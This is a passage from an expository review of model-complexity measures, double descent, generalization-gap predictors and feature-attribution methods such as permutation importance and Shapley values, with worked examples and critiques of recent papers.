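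The boosting experiment had the same structure. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. The original experiment added trees with ten leaves until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. Again, neither adding trees nor averaging more models produced a second descent on its own.

Adding features to a linear regression has a different effect once there are more features than training examples. The experiment converted each image into p random wave-shaped features and fitted the labels by least squares, taking the smallest-norm solution once p exceeded n, the number of training examples. Curth and colleagues proved that a two-step method gives the same solution. The first step ignores the labels and finds the n directions in which the training examples vary, called principal components. The second uses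 the labels to fit one coefficient for each direction. Adding features beyond n therefore changes the directions but not the number of coefficients fitted in the second step.

This let them separate the number of fitted components from the number of surplus features. Test error followed a U shape as the number of fitted components grew, and fell steadily as the number of surplus features grew. By switching several times between increasing one and increasing the other, they produced curves with several peaks, some at parameter counts above n. A second descent could occur even in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

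Moving the peak is strong evidence that crossing p = n doesn't by itself cause the second descent. The argument is most convincing for trees and boosting, where the experimenters changed the method partway along the axis. In regression, anyone who keeps adding features and takes the exact fit with the smallest norm automatically switches methods at p = n. The decomposition explains the resulting peak, but an analyst who follows the usual procedure will still see it.

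### Counting parameters on new inputs

Curth and colleagues then looked for a single measure that would put both scales on one axis. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights for an input x, label noise of variance σ² gives the prediction a variance of σ²·‖s(x)‖². Their effective number of parameters for a set of m inputs is

(n/m)·Σ ‖s(xⱼ)‖²,

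which is n times the mean squared length of the weights. The k-nearest-neighbour method gives k labels a weight of 1/k each, so the squared length is 1/k and the count is n/k, the same as its degrees of freedom.

Unlike degrees of freedom, this count can be calculated for inputs outside the training set. The table gives its values for linear regression with 100 examples, calculated from the variance formulas above.

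| Features | Count on training inputs | Count on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Past the threshold, the model reproduces each training label, so the count on training inputs stays at 100. The count on new inputs falls because the model spreads its weight over many labels, and their noise partly cancels. A model with 1,000 features is therefore simpler than one with 20 when the count is taken on new inputs.

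In the experiments, too, the count on new inputs rose with leaves, boosting rounds and fitted components, and fell with extra trees, extra boosted models and surplus features. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, the double descent curves became U-shaped. Each plot contains a family of these curves, because adding trees or surplus features also lowered the error at a given number of leaves, boosting rounds or fitted components. Two models with the same count can therefore have different errors.

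The 2023 study left the question open for deep networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the count to these networks by approximating training as a series of small linear steps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the count on test inputs again accounted for the second descent, and concluded that bigger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen examples.

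In an earlier explanation, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applied the effective dimension formula from kernel ridge regression to the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Among models with almost no training loss, those with a lower effective dimension predicted better. Wilson likewise attributes the second descent to larger models being more compressible at a similar training loss. Curth and colleagues object that the Hessian measure can't explain double descent in linear regression, because the measure doesn't fall once p exceeds n.

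The algebra supports the objection when the penalty and the scale of the features are fixed. Adding a feature to a linear model can't lower any eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between examples. The effective dimension grows with each eigenvalue, so it can fall only if something else changes, such as the scaling of the features.

### Similarity between feature vectors

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, measure what a model could do before it sees any labels. If a model gives every input the same feature vector, it can only output a constant. If the vectors of different inputs are at right angles, its prediction for one input doesn't constrain its prediction for another. Feature-similarity complexity is

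1 − E[cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′)],

where φ(x) is the feature vector of x, and E averages over pairs of random inputs. It runs from 0 for parallel vectors to 1 for vectors at right angles. The cosine equals k(x, x′)/√(k(x, x)·k(x′, x′)), so the kernel is enough to calculate it. In practice the researchers average over pairs of distinct examples in a dataset.

For the polynomial kernel (c + x·x′)^p, they proved that complexity rises strictly with the degree p. On the four inputs of the four-bit example with c = 1, complexity is 0.85, 0.96 and 0.98 for degrees 1, 2 and 3. For Matérn kernels, which include the Gaussian and Laplacian, complexity falls strictly as the kernel's width, or length scale, grows. A very wide kernel treats all inputs as nearly identical and has a complexity near 0, while a very narrow one treats all distinct inputs as unrelated.

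For nearest neighbours, feature-similarity complexity is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1). It falls as k grows, as does the effective parameter count, but on a very different scale. With 1,000 examples, going from one neighbour to five cuts the parameter count from 1,000 to 200 but lowers feature-similarity complexity only from 1 to 0.996.

Feature-similarity complexity ignores penalties on the coefficients, since these change the fitted function but not the features. Allerbo and Schön give an example of two kernel ridge regressions in which the one with the narrower kernel and stronger penalty has higher complexity by this measure but fewer degrees of freedom. They describe this as the difference between the complexity of a model and the complexity of a function.

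Because the cosine is squared, a model that can represent classifier C can have a complexity of 0, the same as a model that can output only a constant. For example, suppose a model multiplies x1·x3·x4 by one adjustable coefficient, with bits written as −1 and +1. Its feature vectors are +1 and −1, so the squared cosine between any two of them is 1 and its complexity is 0.

### Does the second descent survive?

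Allerbo and Schön reran the double descent experiments with their measure on the horizontal axis. The second descent remained for random wave features and for forests. It disappeared for neural networks and for gradient boosting, where they varied the depth of the trees.

For neural networks, Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. This vector changes during training, so they average the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more. On MNIST, Belkin and colleagues had started each small network from the trained weights of a slightly smaller one, but the large networks from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting method changed, and the large networks were less complex by Allerbo and Schön's measure. On photographs of cats and dogs, Allerbo and Schön started every network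 from random weights. Error still descended twice as they added hidden units, but complexity eventually fell, and there was no second descent when they plotted error against complexity.

They also dispute the evidence from Curth and colleagues. If the labels are pure noise with variance σ², they proved, the expected squared error of a weighted-sum method on new data is

σ²·(1 + count/n).

They conclude that the parameter count on new inputs is essentially defined in terms of the generalization error and so can't show double descent.

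This is partly right. When labels depend on the inputs, the expected error also includes the squared bias, which is the error that would remain if noise had no effect on the fit. The count therefore measures the part of the error that comes from noise. We would expect error to rise with one of its own components, so the right-hand side of the U is weak evidence for the theory behind it. But under pure noise the formula gives a straight line, not a U. The left-hand side, where error falls as the count rises, depends on the bias, which the formula leaves out. For linear methods, the count also requires no test labels.

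The new measure has its own problem with random features. As the number of features grows, the measure approaches a limit set by the kernel, and the remaining difference shrinks roughly as one over the number of features. Allerbo and Schön used 1,000 training examples, so beyond the threshold the measure can rise by only about a thousandth. Test error plotted against it therefore falls almost vertically in the second descent, which suggests that something else drove the improvement.

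For fixed features, the measure depends only on the inputs and the kernel, but for networks and boosting it also depends on how training went. Double descent disappears in exactly the cases where the measure depends on training, so the contrast may come from the measure as much as from the models. The experiments were also small. The networks used images of 8 × 8 pixels, and their complexity estimates used 20 training images at a time.

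Random forests show how far the measures disagree. Adding fully grown trees to a forest generally lowers test error or leaves it unchanged. The table shows how each measure changes as trees are added. The results for degrees of freedom come from a simulation by Allerbo and Schön with 20 examples and one feature.

| Measure | As the forest gains trees |
|---|---|
| Total number of leaves | Rises |
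| Average number of leaves per tree | Stays about the same |
| Rademacher complexity | Does not fall |
| Degrees of freedom on training inputs | Rises, then falls |
| Parameter count on new inputs | Falls |
| Feature-similarity complexity | Rises |

Each of these measures can be correct, because they measure different properties. A forest can represent more functions than a tree, yet its predictions are less sensitive to noise in any one label. The count on new inputs is the best suited to estimating how much noise will reach the predictions. Feature-similarity complexity is better suited to comparing kernels before training, but it does not predict the peak at p = n.

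### Forecasting the generalization gap

A held-out test set measures a trained network's generalization gap more reliably than any formula. Researchers still try to predict the gap from the network and its training data, because a successful measure might explain why some networks generalize better than others. They check their predictions against the test set.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks (a standard type for images), systematically varying the training settings, and examined more than 40 measures. Some looked promising and others failed surprisingly. Two measures that combined the size of the weights with sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights are disturbed, had Kendall rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 with the gap between training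 and test performance. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A measure that predicts well on average can still fail consistently under particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined the worst cases for 24 measures derived from the earlier study, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Every measure had at least one experimental condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. This is a severe standard, since a single bad condition is enough to fail. Some measures did well in 90 percent of conditions on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but none was robust across SVHN and CIFAR-10 together.

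### Measures that move when test error doesn't

In the position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) asked how much a measure changes when a small change in training barely affects the network's performance. Their main example is the path norm. To calculate it, one multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds the products over all paths and takes the square root. Many researchers regard it as the strongest measure based on the size of the weights, partly because multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves it unchanged.

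They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with between 100 and 50,000 examples.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | Trend with more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 10⁵ | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts near 10⁵ to 10⁶ | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

Both optimizers and the learning rates are standard. Test error was similar in all three cases, but the path norm differed by a factor of about a million.

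With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm also rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the course of training, and it was still rising after the network had fitted every training label. This is probably because a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging all its scores, even if no predicted class changes. Zhang and Louis proved that, for certain networks with normalization layers, two different training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights under one grow arbitrarily larger than under the other. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then give different values to the same classifier.

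A good measure must be stable, but stability is far from sufficient, and some other measures were stable but uninformative. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error using the distance between a distribution over weights chosen before training and one centred on the trained weights. One such measure was fairly stable across optimizers, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Louis also examined a bound based on compressing the network, which is among the tightest known. Its complexity term hardly changed with the number of examples, and the bound came close to the test error mainly because the compressed network already made many errors on the training data. The parameter count is perfectly stable, but it cannot predict differences in performance between networks of the same size.

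### An alternative based on functions

Zhang and Louis favour an alternative based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. If that probability is high, the architecture suits the task, and the bound on error is low. This resembles the Occam bound, but uses the probability of functions instead of the length of their descriptions. The bound was close to the test error, ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. Louis helped to develop the measure and co-wrote the earlier studies of networks with random weights.

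The bound's formula contains only the architecture and the data, so its steadiness across optimizers is not evidence in its favour. The real tests were the comparisons across datasets and noise levels, and the bound did well on them. But it gives the same value to every network with the same architecture and training set, so it can't explain why one training recipe beats another. The researchers also have to estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates extremely wide networks and leaves out the way ordinary networks learn new features. They used two-class versions of the datasets. The bound also applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may not behave like the one in use.

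Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, since different optimizers can lead to different functions. They agree that it should when the function changes, but they object to measures that change a lot while predictions and test error stay almost the same. Similar test error doesn't guarantee similar predictions, as the underspecification experiments showed, so the path norm could in principle be responding to a real difference between the functions. The proof about training schedules is stronger here because it compares identical functions.

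### Curvature and the soft rank

Many researchers expect networks in flat regions of the loss to generalize better than those in sharp ones. They usually measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, or by its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. (The local learning coefficient is also about flatness, but it uses the volume of a region instead of the curvature at a point.)

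In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) argue that these are the wrong summaries. They use the soft rank, Σ e/(e + λ), where the e are the Hessian's eigenvalues and λ is the weight decay strength. This is the same formula as the effective dimension. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 1,000 and λ is 0.1. The trace is 1,001, almost all of it from the second direction. The soft rank is 0.91 + 1.00 = 1.91, so both directions count about equally.

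The experiments used three small network designs trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with varying numbers of examples, weight decay, batch sizes and learning rates. They used the Fisher information matrix, estimated from training data, in place of the closely related Hessian. The table gives Kendall correlations with the gap.

| Measure | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
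| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92 |
| Soft rank, cheaper approximation | 0.78 | 89 |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54 |

There is a theoretical reason for the good result. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with probability 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For a calibrated network that meets some further conditions, the expected gap in loss is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of training examples.

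A network that overfits is not calibrated, so Shoham and colleagues multiply its soft rank by the ratio of its squared error to its average uncertainty. On the training data, this ratio approaches zero as the network becomes confident and correct. On new data it can grow without limit, because the network is also confident when it is wrong. The ratio on new data therefore can't be estimated from the training data, and the soft rank predicted less well as overfitting increased.

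The correlation of 0.84 may also be inflated. If it pools all the networks, many of the comparisons are between networks trained on different datasets, or on 5,000 and 20,000 examples, where the gaps differ a lot. The soft rank, unlike the trace, also includes the weight decay, which the researchers varied and which affects the gap directly. Changing one setting at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

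### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the earlier combined measures did badly because they reduced sharpness and complexity to one number. They kept the two separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one network was lower on both. That network should have the smaller generalization gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which that network has the larger gap, and it would be about 50 percent if the two measures were unrelated to the gap.

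They tried four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The table shows contradiction rates, in percent, for two of the complexity measures. The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights. The function norm is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. "Local" sharpness is the trace of a Hessian adjusted for the size of each weight. "Wide" sharpness is the average rise in loss after adding random noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

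| Networks | Parameter norm, local | Parameter norm, wide | Function norm, local | Function norm, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18, no batch normalization | 49.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, no batch normalization | 61.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet, no batch normalization | 51.0 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 31.3 |
| Four groups pooled across architectures | 65.6 | 29.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
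| Eight groups pooled across architectures and optimizers | 64.6 | 27.0 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

Adding wide sharpness made the parameter norm a useful predictor of performance for two of the networks without batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. It helped less when Cheng and colleagues pooled different networks, where the function norm did much better. No pair of measures worked well for WideResNet without batch normalization, and they don't know whether predicting its performance requires better measurements or a third factor.

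Cheng and colleagues also found that the width of the disturbance mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large differences that Shoham and colleagues found between summaries of curvature, because the trace and the largest eigenvalue did badly in both studies, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test the soft rank.

The contradiction rate leaves out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, so a low rate doesn't mean the measures can rank all the networks. For the eight pooled groups, the function norm and wide sharpness together contradicted the gap in 6.6 percent of eligible pairs, but a linear formula based on the two measures explained 32 percent of the variation in the gap.

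The function norm's success may also be partly due to how the study defines the gap, which is test loss minus training loss. Doubling all the scores of a network that already fits its training data doesn't change any predicted class, so test accuracy stays the same. But the function norm doubles, and with cross-entropy loss the penalty for a confident mistake roughly doubles too. The training loss stays near zero, so the gap rises along with the function norm. Repeating the comparison with the gap in error rates would show how much of the result depends on this effect.

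## Finding reliance by changing the inputs

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a feature is to change that feature and see whether the classifier's answers change or become less accurate. A complexity measure might not identify the features a classifier relies on, even if it predicts the generalization gap perfectly.

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any classifier that an analyst can run on new inputs:

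1. Measure the classifier's average loss on a dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the examples and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the loss again, without retraining.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

For n examples, the importance of feature j is

(1/n)·Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − (1/n)·Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L is the loss and xᵢ′ is example i with its shuffled value of feature j.

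In the four-bit example, shuffling a single bit lowers accuracy as much as replacing it with a coin toss. The first four rows of the table show these losses in points. In the last two rows, the shuffle moves two bits together, so each example gets both values from the same donor.

| Shuffled | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| x2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
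| x1 and x2 together | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| x3 and x4 together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C loses 50 points when either x3 or x4 is shuffled alone and nothing when they are shuffled together, because they still match and cancel. Its four single-bit scores add up to 150 points, although no shuffle can make it lose more than 50, so permutation scores are not shares of a total. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends shuffling whole groups when the features inside a group are highly correlated and the groups depend little on each other. Here, shuffling by group correctly shows that any perfect classifier needs the first pair and not the second, but it hides the differences between A, B and C.

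Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, which can differ from how much its output does. The same paper trained boosted trees on 20 features that had nothing to do with the target. The trees overfitted, so their predictions depended on many of the features. These predictions were already useless on test data, so shuffling the features did not make them worse, and permutation importance rated every feature as irrelevant. Comparing the predictions before and after the shuffle, instead of the losses, shows which features affect the output.

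### Inputs that cannot occur

After the shuffle, A is wrong only on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, and no such input occurs in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to permutation importance for this reason in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add the example of retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The training data contains nothing like these cases, so the model's answers to them are extrapolations.

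Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters with artificial data, in which the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their weights for linear regression, random forests and neural networks. When two of the features with weight 1 were given a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked those two above the other features with weight 1, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear regression didn't change, so the distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

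A smaller simulation shows where it comes from. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no effect on it but was strongly correlated with x1. The training points lay along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling spread them over the whole square, including two corners with almost no data. In those corners, each tree of a random forest predicts an average from one of the two populated corners, depending on whether the tree happened to split on x1 or x2. Changing x2 alone therefore changes the forest's prediction, so x2 appears to matter. Neural networks had a different problem, as one hundred networks trained on such data agreed along the diagonal but varied widely away from it.

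These experiments compare importance scores with the formula that generated the target, and by that standard the scores for x2 are wrong. The scores may still describe the forest correctly, because its predictions do change with x2 in the empty corners. The simulations therefore show that permutation importance is a poor guide to the process behind the data, but not that it misdescribes the model.

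### Conditional importance

Conditional importance uses the same formula, but keeps the altered inputs realistic by drawing the new value of feature j from its distribution among examples with the same values of all the other features. A common way to approximate this is to predict feature j from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the examples, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the possible range. They instead convert each feature to the scale of a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new points follow the distribution of the data if the converted features are jointly normal.

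In the four-bit data, any three bits determine the fourth, so conditional shuffling always replaces a bit with the same value. Shuffling any feature this way therefore leaves the predictions of A, B and C unchanged. The method never uses an input on which the three classifiers differ.

When features are imperfectly correlated, conditional importance shrinks but doesn't reach zero. Hooker and Mentch derive formulas for permutation and conditional importance in linear regression with squared error. A feature with weight β has a permutation importance of about 2β² times its variance. Conditional importance uses only the variance that remains once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of each one's variance remains, so each feature's conditional importance is about four fifths lower than its permutation importance.

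In the researchers' simulations, retraining without a feature, or with a shuffled version of it, ranked features the same way as conditional importance. The choice of method also matters on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked among the important features by ordinary permutation, but it was quite unimportant when the researchers shuffled the temperature values and retrained the forest. The retrained forest probably relied on the dataset's "feels-like" temperature instead.

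A conditional score of zero can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the feature or that it relies heavily on the feature, which has a copy among the other inputs. Anyone who uses conditional importance to audit a classifier needs another way to rule out the second possibility.

### Shapley values

Permutation and conditional importance both change one feature while the others stay in place. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, consider every combination of known and unknown features. They explain one prediction at a time. The analyst starts with all the features unknown, so the best guess at the output is its average. The features of the input then become known one by one in some order, and each receives credit for the change in the expected output when it joins. Averaging over all orders gives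 its Shapley value:

φⱼ = (1/p!)·Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here p is the number of features, the sum runs over all p! orders, S is the set of features that come before j in the order, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. For any input, the values add up to the classifier's output for that input minus the average output.

The formula doesn't specify how to choose values for the unknown features when computing v(S). As in functional decomposition, the marginal version ignores the known features when drawing these values, and the conditional version draws them only from examples that match the known features. The table gives both versions for the input 1111. Every classifier outputs 1 for this input and has an average output of 0.5.

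| Version | Classifier | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | C | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Conditional | A, B and C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The row for C shows how the averaging works. If x1 becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, because the unknown x3 and x4 come from the same example, so they match and cancel. When x3 becomes known next, x4 is equally likely to match it or not, and the expected output falls back to 0.5. When x4 becomes known, the output returns to 1. In this order, x1 receives a credit of 0.5, x3 receives −0.5 and x4 receives 0.5. If x3 becomes known first instead, the expected output doesn't change. Averaged over all the orders, x1 receives four times the credit of x3, although shuffling either one alone does the same damage.

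Under the conditional version, knowing either x1 or x2 determines the output of all three classifiers. Whichever comes first gets all the credit, so the two share it equally. Conditional importance instead gives both of them zero, because it is only measured with the other copy present.

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so practical software has to approximate. The most widely used package is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined its values by the conditional version and approximated them with the marginal version, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by bringing it closer to the conditional version.

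### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues also answer the objection about impossible inputs by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers fed into a program. No patient can be a pregnant man, but a program will accept a row that describes one and return an answer. The inputs cause the output however the real features are related, so an experimenter can set one input and leave the others unchanged.

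Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version of Shapley values is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model, because a feature the model never uses always gets zero, while conditional values are true to the data, because they spread credit over all the features that carry the same information. Suppose a model's score is 2x1 + 3x2, both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is x1 = x2 = 1. The marginal values are 2 and 3. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 2.45 and 2.55. Conditional values can even credit a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit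 because it is correlated with the features in the model.

They tested the two versions on two tasks. In the first, a logistic regression predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. In the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, but computed an artificial drug response from 40 genes chosen at random. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Wherever they cut off the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

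The loan result follows almost directly from the definitions. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is how much the score changes when that feature returns to its average. The result also doesn't show what a real applicant should do, since someone who changes one feature of their finances usually changes others too. The gene result is a fairer test, because the researchers knew the answer independently of both methods. But they also got a similar improvement by keeping the marginal version and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

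In the four-bit example, someone who wants to know which sensors carry information about the label should use the conditional values, which correctly identify x1 and x2. Someone who has already installed B and wants to know which sensor failure would break it needs the marginal values. Shuffled inputs are realistic for this second purpose. Shuffling x2 reproduces what happens when its sensor breaks and starts to deliver random bits, so inputs that were impossible while the sensor worked can now occur.

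Still, there is a serious argument for ignoring behaviour on unrealistic inputs, because a dishonest developer can choose it freely. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, describe an attack in which a model discriminates on every real input but applies a harmless rule to the artificial inputs that explanation software creates, so the software reports the harmless rule. They propose a test, AXE, that judges an explanation only on real data. It takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real examples most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the input being explained. The paper reports that AXE detected the manipulation every time.

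But AXE has the same weakness as conditional importance. On the four-bit data, x2 alone is enough to recover all of A's predictions, so AXE would give the highest score to an explanation of A that names x2. The attack shows that a classifier's answers on unrealistic inputs can be deceptive, but A and B show that those answers can also be the only evidence of which sensor it uses. An auditor who suspects deception should therefore use both kinds of test and investigate any disagreement.

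### Large weights on uninformative features

Without any of these methods, anyone can read a linear classifier's weights. Each weight shows how the score responds when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, provided that the reader allows for the feature's units. But a large weight doesn't mean that the feature itself carries information about the label. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then draw maps of the weights.

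Suppose one electrode records a brain signal s plus electrical noise d, and a second electrode records only the noise:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

The signal s is −1 or +1 and is also the label. The noise is independent of s and normally distributed with variance 1. The score x1 − x2 equals s exactly, so a perfect linear classifier has the weights 1 and −1. The second electrode gets as large a weight as the first, although on its own it predicts the label no better than chance. A map of the weights would show a strong effect at the second electrode, which records only noise.

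Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern, which gives each feature's covariance with the score, divided by the variance of the score:

a = Σw / Var(w·x),

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In this example Σw is (1 + 1 − 1, 1 − 1), or (1, 0), and the variance of the score is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly places the signal at the first electrode.

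The classifier does rely on x2, though, as its weight of −1 indicates. Shuffling x2 replaces the matching noise with unrelated noise and lowers accuracy from 100 to 76 percent. The best classifier that uses x1 alone reaches 84 percent. Conditional methods also assign importance to x2, because x2 reveals the label once x1 is known. An engineer who wants to remove an electrode should look at the weights, because they describe how the classifier computes its answer. The pattern describes which measurements vary with that answer, so it is more useful to a neuroscientist who wants to locate the signal.

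It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a feature with no weight is uninformative. A gives x2 a weight of zero, although x2 predicts the label perfectly. With bits written as −1 and +1, the pattern on the four-bit data is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both A and B, so it is true to the data in the sense of Chen and colleagues and can't be used to distinguish the two classifiers.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

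*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) contains the best-known of several proofs that attribution methods cannot do everything users want from them. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a method based on the slope of the output. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. If the model family is rich enough, a user who sees only these scores may be able to do no better than guess at random about how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output.

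A case with one feature shows why. Let the feature take the values 1 to 5 equally often, and compare two models:

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model G | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Output of model H | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models output 1 on average and 2 when the feature is 3. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to be the difference, +1, in both cases. But raising the feature from 3 to 4 raises G's output and lowers H's. A loan applicant who learns that a feature contributed +1 therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

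The theorem requires a family of models, such as neural networks, that contains functions like G and H. It doesn't apply to linear models, where a positive score for a feature above its average always means that raising the feature raises the output. The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead users about most of the networks that people train. It also doesn't cover permutation importance, because those scores don't add up to a fixed total. The theorem restricts only users who can't run the model. Anyone else can set the feature to 4 and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once the user has decided what they want to know.

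*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) suggests that the gap between scores and local behaviour occurs in practice. The researchers trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15 percent of the best. In about one comparison in ten, SHAP named different top features for two models given the same input. The researchers then tested whether each model responded more strongly than the other to a small shift in its own top feature. The test failed 76 percent of the time for house prices and 66 percent for wine. They suspect that many differences between explanations are artefacts of the explanation method. Alternatively, the test and SHAP may measure different things, since a small shift in one feature reveals the local slope, while a Shapley value compares the input with the whole dataset.

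Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a higher attribution score and another that gives the second a higher score. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair without ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of Shapley values.

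Classifiers A and B are enough to show how the proof works. A complete ranking must put either x1 or x2 above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both classifiers. But a ranking faithful to A puts x1 above x2, and one faithful to B puts x2 above x1, so a complete and stable ranking must be unfaithful to one of them.

This argument is sound, but it nearly restates its assumption. If two models rely on different features, no single list can describe both. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't imply that the scores for a particular model are wrong. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, but Lean can't check whether real training satisfies the assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that always returns the same model, or to one with a built-in preference among the features.

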